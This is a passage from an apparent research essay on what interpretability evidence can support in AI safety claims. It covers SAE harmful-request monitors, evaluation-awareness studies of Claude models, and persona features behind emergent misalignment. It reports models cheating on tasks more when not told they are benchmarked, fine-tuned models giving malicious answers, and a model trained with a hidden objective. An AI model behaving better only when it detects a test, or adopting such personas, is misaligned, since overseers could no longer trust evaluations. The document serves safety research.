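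## What safety claims need from features

Developers use interpretability to support at least five kinds of safety claim, and the evidence they need about features depends on the claim. For example, developers need to know whether language identity is one feature or several dozen if they claim to have listed every feature in a model, but not if they only want to detect which language the model is about to write in.

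### Five kinds of claim

A developer might claim that a monitor detects some behaviour, that a model represents something (such as whether it is being tested), that a feature causes a behaviour, that a dangerous mechanism is absent, or that an account of the model is complete. The table applies the six criteria to these claims. "Helps" means that meeting the criterion would strengthen the claim but isn't essential. The entries are inferences from the criteria, not an established standard.

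| Claim | Independent methods | Predicts new cases | Natural route | Specific effects | Stated unit | Measured remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects a behaviour | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The model represents something | Helps | Yes | Only if "represents" implies use | No | Helps | No |
| A feature causes a behaviour | Helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| A dangerous mechanism is absent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes |
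| The account is complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor only has to flag new cases correctly. It could do this even if it read a mixture of fifty properties that the model never uses together.

An absence claim, such as the claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving users, covers the whole model, so a single counterexample makes it false. To defend that claim, researchers must define what would count as such a mechanism and search with methods that have different blind spots. They must also establish that their "deception" latents are active whenever the model deceives, check routes the model uses only occasionally, and find out how much of the computation they left out. It matters less whether the mechanism also does other things, because it would be just as dangerous.

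### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to detect harmful requests. Their team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted evidence that they were useful for a task other people cared about. They compared linear probes with SAE classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe learns one direction from labelled examples and can use every number in the activation, while the SAE classifiers could use only one or a few latents.

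They expected the SAE classifiers to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts, while a classifier limited to a few latents for things like danger or violence should be less able to.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put harmful-sounding text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in the text. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that the training set didn't include.

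The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. No classifier using a single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

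The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals scored less than 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

This is good evidence against using these SAEs as monitors, but much weaker evidence against features being real. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or that their SAEs may have failed to learn the right ones. In a discussion of the results, a member of the DeepMind team argued that a complete and clear set of concepts should have done better. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ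 slightly from the prompt labellers' concept. In that case a latent could match a real feature exactly and still be a worse detector. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs predict the model's own behaviour, such as its refusals, which would be a fairer test of whether features are real.

The comparison also understates one use of SAEs. By inspecting latents, the researchers noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental clues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

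Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAE probes with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed conditions. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler tools also found flaws in the data about as well. Goodfire has since objected that such tests mostly used clean labels and conditions close to those in training, which could undervalue SAEs. This objection applies less to these two studies, because both deliberately changed the conditions and Kantamneni's group also tested wrong labels.

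An AUROC of 0.999 isn't enough to judge a monitor in use, because it doesn't specify a threshold for raising the alarm. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms.

### Does the model represent being tested?

A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Anthropic therefore checks both what a model writes and its activations for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests.

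An early example comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that latents related to fake or suspicious content became more active on its test prompts over the course of training. When researchers suppressed such representations, some misaligned behaviour became more common.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using SAE features alongside attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A review by thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the main result, that suppressing the representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 using three directions,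 and the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

The Opus 4.6 result has two plausible explanations. The model may behave better when it classifies a prompt as a likely test, in which case it would help with misuse more often in real use than in testing. Or checking for a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would behave the same way in real use. thezvi thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right.

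Researchers could check whether "being tested" is the right label for the direction by comparing prompts from real but clumsy fraudsters, which are suspicious but aren't tests, with test prompts that look entirely ordinary. If the direction is active on the fraudsters' prompts and inactive on the ordinary-looking tests, "suspicious request" would be a better label. The direction may also be only part of the representation, because steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but seems to have had much less effect on awareness that the model didn't mention.

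For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a different measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal evidence links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

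cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of all audit transcripts. If awareness makes no difference, we should also expect 2% without it. If awareness prevents all misbehaviour, then every case came from the 57% of transcripts without it, and the rate among those is 2/0.57, or about 3.5%. If awareness makes the model misbehave more, perhaps because it thinks nothing is at stake, the rate without awareness is below 2%. The figure of 43% is compatible with all three.

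A behavioural experiment can measure how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour, without identifying any feature. In a tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. However, the test covers one change to one kind of task, and a model that is told it is in a benchmark may not act like one that works this out for itself.

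### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. The group, at OpenAI, produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

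1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and recorded the average strength of each of 2.1 million SAE latents in the middle layer.
2. They ranked the latents by how much they had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents.
4. They adjusted the steering strengths to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less, and kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

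The strongest of the ten latents was a "toxic persona" latent, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the advice easier to predict. Those characters also do other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads.

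Some of the evidence for this account doesn't depend on SAEs. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, and the models sometimes took on personas such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

The toxic persona latent also passed tests on new cases. It rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the resulting models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive in others. A developer who treats the latent as an early warning and rejects every model in which it rises may therefore reject some that would never misbehave.

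The toxic persona latent's effects were only partly specific. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of misbehaviour, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single latent. The toxic persona latent is therefore more accurately described as one cause of emergent misalignment than as the only one.

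The evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through these latents is weaker, because the researchers chose steering strengths by how coherent the answers were rather than by how much the latents had risen in fine-tuning. The subtraction results are more convincing than the addition results because they start from a change that fine-tuning produced. A closer test would return the latent in a misaligned model to its strength before fine-tuning on each prompt and measure how much misalignment remained. Choosing ten latents from 1,000 by the size of their effects also tends to exaggerate those effects, although these latents worked across several misaligned models.

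*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the result isn't limited to GPT-4o. The study also used SAEs, comparing four open-weight models before and after similar fine-tuning. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of misaligned answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

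Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it easily, and compared models before and after brief fine-tuning. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they needed the misalignment prompts to find out which latents mattered.

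### The proxy problem

An SAE is a proxy for the model, so it can miss some of the model's mechanisms and contain others that the model doesn't have. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search an SAE and find no deception mechanism, the model could still have one, because the search may have missed it or the SAE may not contain it.

The DeepMind experiment is a small example. The rebuilt activations had lost some information about harmful intent, and the loss was hardly noticeable until the researchers tried unfamiliar prompts. A search for deception among an SAE's features could likewise miss a mechanism that the SAE failed to capture.

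Researchers also search only part of the proxy. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. That conclusion would be wrong if the model deceived people partly through a latent with a harmless label, such as "reassuring tone".

Searching repeatedly helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a model does have a deception feature and that any one search finds it with a probability of 0.3. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. If five searches are independent, the chance that they all miss the feature is

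(1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Real searches miss some of the same features. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no SAE captures the feature, for example because it is spread thinly over many latents, and that each search otherwise finds it half the time. A single search still succeeds 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), but the chance that five searches all fail is now about 42% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁵).

| Number of searches | All miss the feature, if independent | All miss the feature, with a shared blind spot |
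|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 40% |

If searches share a blind spot, more searches of the same type soon add almost no evidence. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had a deception feature should lower this to about 4% after five independent searches fail to find one, but only to about 9% if the searches share a blind spot. A method that doesn't use SAEs would be more informative than fifteen more SAE searches.

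Researchers could estimate how often their methods succeed by planting a mechanism in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Marks has since noted that a simple search of the training data by meaning also worked. Such exercises can show which methods fail when tested on the same models, but a planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

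### A gene for depression and a feature for deception

The search for "a gene for depression" shows another way that a search for "a feature for deception" could go wrong. For decades, psychiatric geneticists studied candidate genes, chosen mainly for their known roles in the brain. The most famous is a gene for a protein that transports serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to send signals. A 2003 study of 847 people reported that those with one version of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Many more studies followed, often with small samples.

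In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. They fixed their analyses in advance and used samples ranging from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They also tried several definitions of depression and tested whether the genes mattered more for people who had suffered hardship or childhood abuse. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants emphasised in earlier studies was associated with depression, either alone or in combination with people's experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

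Claimed features can be compared with other features, just as candidate genes were compared with other genes. A claimed deception feature should affect deception more than random directions do, and more than other latents that are active equally often. A persuasive label isn't enough evidence, just as a plausible role in brain chemistry wasn't enough for a candidate gene.

These results are consistent with genes affecting the risk of depression. Twin studies attribute a little over a third of the variation in that risk to genetic differences, and much larger searches have found hundreds of regions of DNA with very small effects. Deception could similarly depend on many features, most of which also have harmless uses. A model might deceive someone using the same features it uses to track a character's false beliefs in a novel or keep a secret in a game. Researchers could then correctly report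 that the model has no single deception feature, even though it deceives people.

"Deception" may also be too broad a label for one unit. It covers telling lies, leaving out important facts, bluffing at poker and playing a dishonest character, and these may have different mechanisms. A claim that deception is absent must therefore specify which of these behaviors the search covered.

The analogy has limits, because the toxic persona latent had a much larger effect on misalignment than any common gene variant has on depression. The candidate genes show the risk of choosing a unit by its name and testing it on too few cases, but they are not evidence that no feature has a large effect.

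### What a complete account would need

Some researchers hoped to do more than search for particular dangers. Marks describes a plan called enumerative safety, which depends on interpretability that is exhaustive and closely matches the model's computation. Researchers could then easily support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous feature by checking the complete list of its features.

Such a list would need a strict limit on what it left out, and average measures can't provide one. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, and an SAE misses this behavior entirely, raising the prediction loss on that input by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, which nobody would notice.

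*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods should guarantee a limit on how much the details they discard can affect the model. It proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of techniques from physics for describing a system at a coarse scale while tracking which fine details still matter. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe without following each molecule, because the molecules' individual movements average out.

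The proposal is a research agenda, and it is not yet known when the details of a neural network average out in this way. A single unusual phrase could trigger a behaviour that a coarse description leaves out. Greenspan and colleagues think that whether the details average out has to be established for each method. If a guarantee isn't possible, they would accept a test that shows when fine detail can't be ignored.

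### Judging tools by their results

A pragmatist could reply that safety work doesn't need most of this. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can debug a strange failure or detect a deceptive model without finding its true features, because a decent approximation may be enough. They would judge a tool by comparing it with strong alternatives on useful tasks. Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

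This is the right standard for monitors, and the linear probe met it without any claim about the model's units. But the results depend heavily on the test conditions. The classifiers with 20 latents did almost as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, and were noticeably worse only on unfamiliar ones. Even the test on unfamiliar prompts didn't include an attacker who knew about the probe and designed prompts to evade it.

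Steering has the same weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that reduces toxic language on standard tests may fail on new slang or in other languages. The model keeps producing text as usual, so nothing alerts the developer to the failure. They recommend continuing to measure how well these tools work in real use and combining them with safeguards that don't depend on the model's internals.

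For some tasks, researchers have no results to judge a tool by. Marks gives the example of a model that might report either what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. The two reports match whenever the user is right, so researchers may struggle to collect examples where they differ. If researchers instead choose which latents to remove by reading their labels, the labels need to be accurate.

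Marks's group had similarly removed gender-related latents from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They did this without using data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks the approach could help with harder cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

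Evaluation awareness is another problem for pragmatists. If a model cheats less when it detects that it is in a benchmark, as Fable 5.2 did, results from recognisable benchmarks will make it look safer than it is. Evidence about what the model represents can help researchers decide how much to trust those results, so even pragmatists have a use for claims about features.

### Wording that a safety report could defend

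Some developers already word absence claims carefully. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", which reports the result of a search without claiming that no such jailbreak exists. Such a claim is more useful when the report also describes how thorough the search was. Barez and colleagues recommend stating which components researchers examined and what fraction of the computation they covered.

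The table gives possible wording for each kind of claim. The numbers and tests are invented.

| Claim | Wording to avoid | Wording a report could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Our monitor detects harmful requests." | "The monitor caught 97% of harmful requests in our test set, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones. It caught 91% when attackers used jailbreaks that were new to it. We have not tested attackers who know how it works." |
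| Representation | "The model knows when we are testing it." | "A direction in layer 30 distinguishes our tests from real conversations, including real conversations that look suspicious. We have not shown that the model uses this direction." |
| Cause | "We found the feature responsible for harmful advice." | "Returning this latent to its original strength removed 60% of the harmful advice on new prompts. Random changes of the same size removed 2%. We have not explained the other 40%." |
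| Absence | "The model has no deception mechanism." | "We looked for features that cause the model to state things it represents as false. Two SAEs and one method that does not use SAEs found none in 12 of 60 layers. In models where we had planted such a feature, the same search found it 7 times out of 10." |
| Completeness | "We have identified all the model's features." | "Replacing the activations with our description raises the average prediction loss by 0.05. We have no limit on how much it could miss on a single input, so we do not use it to rule out rare behaviour." |
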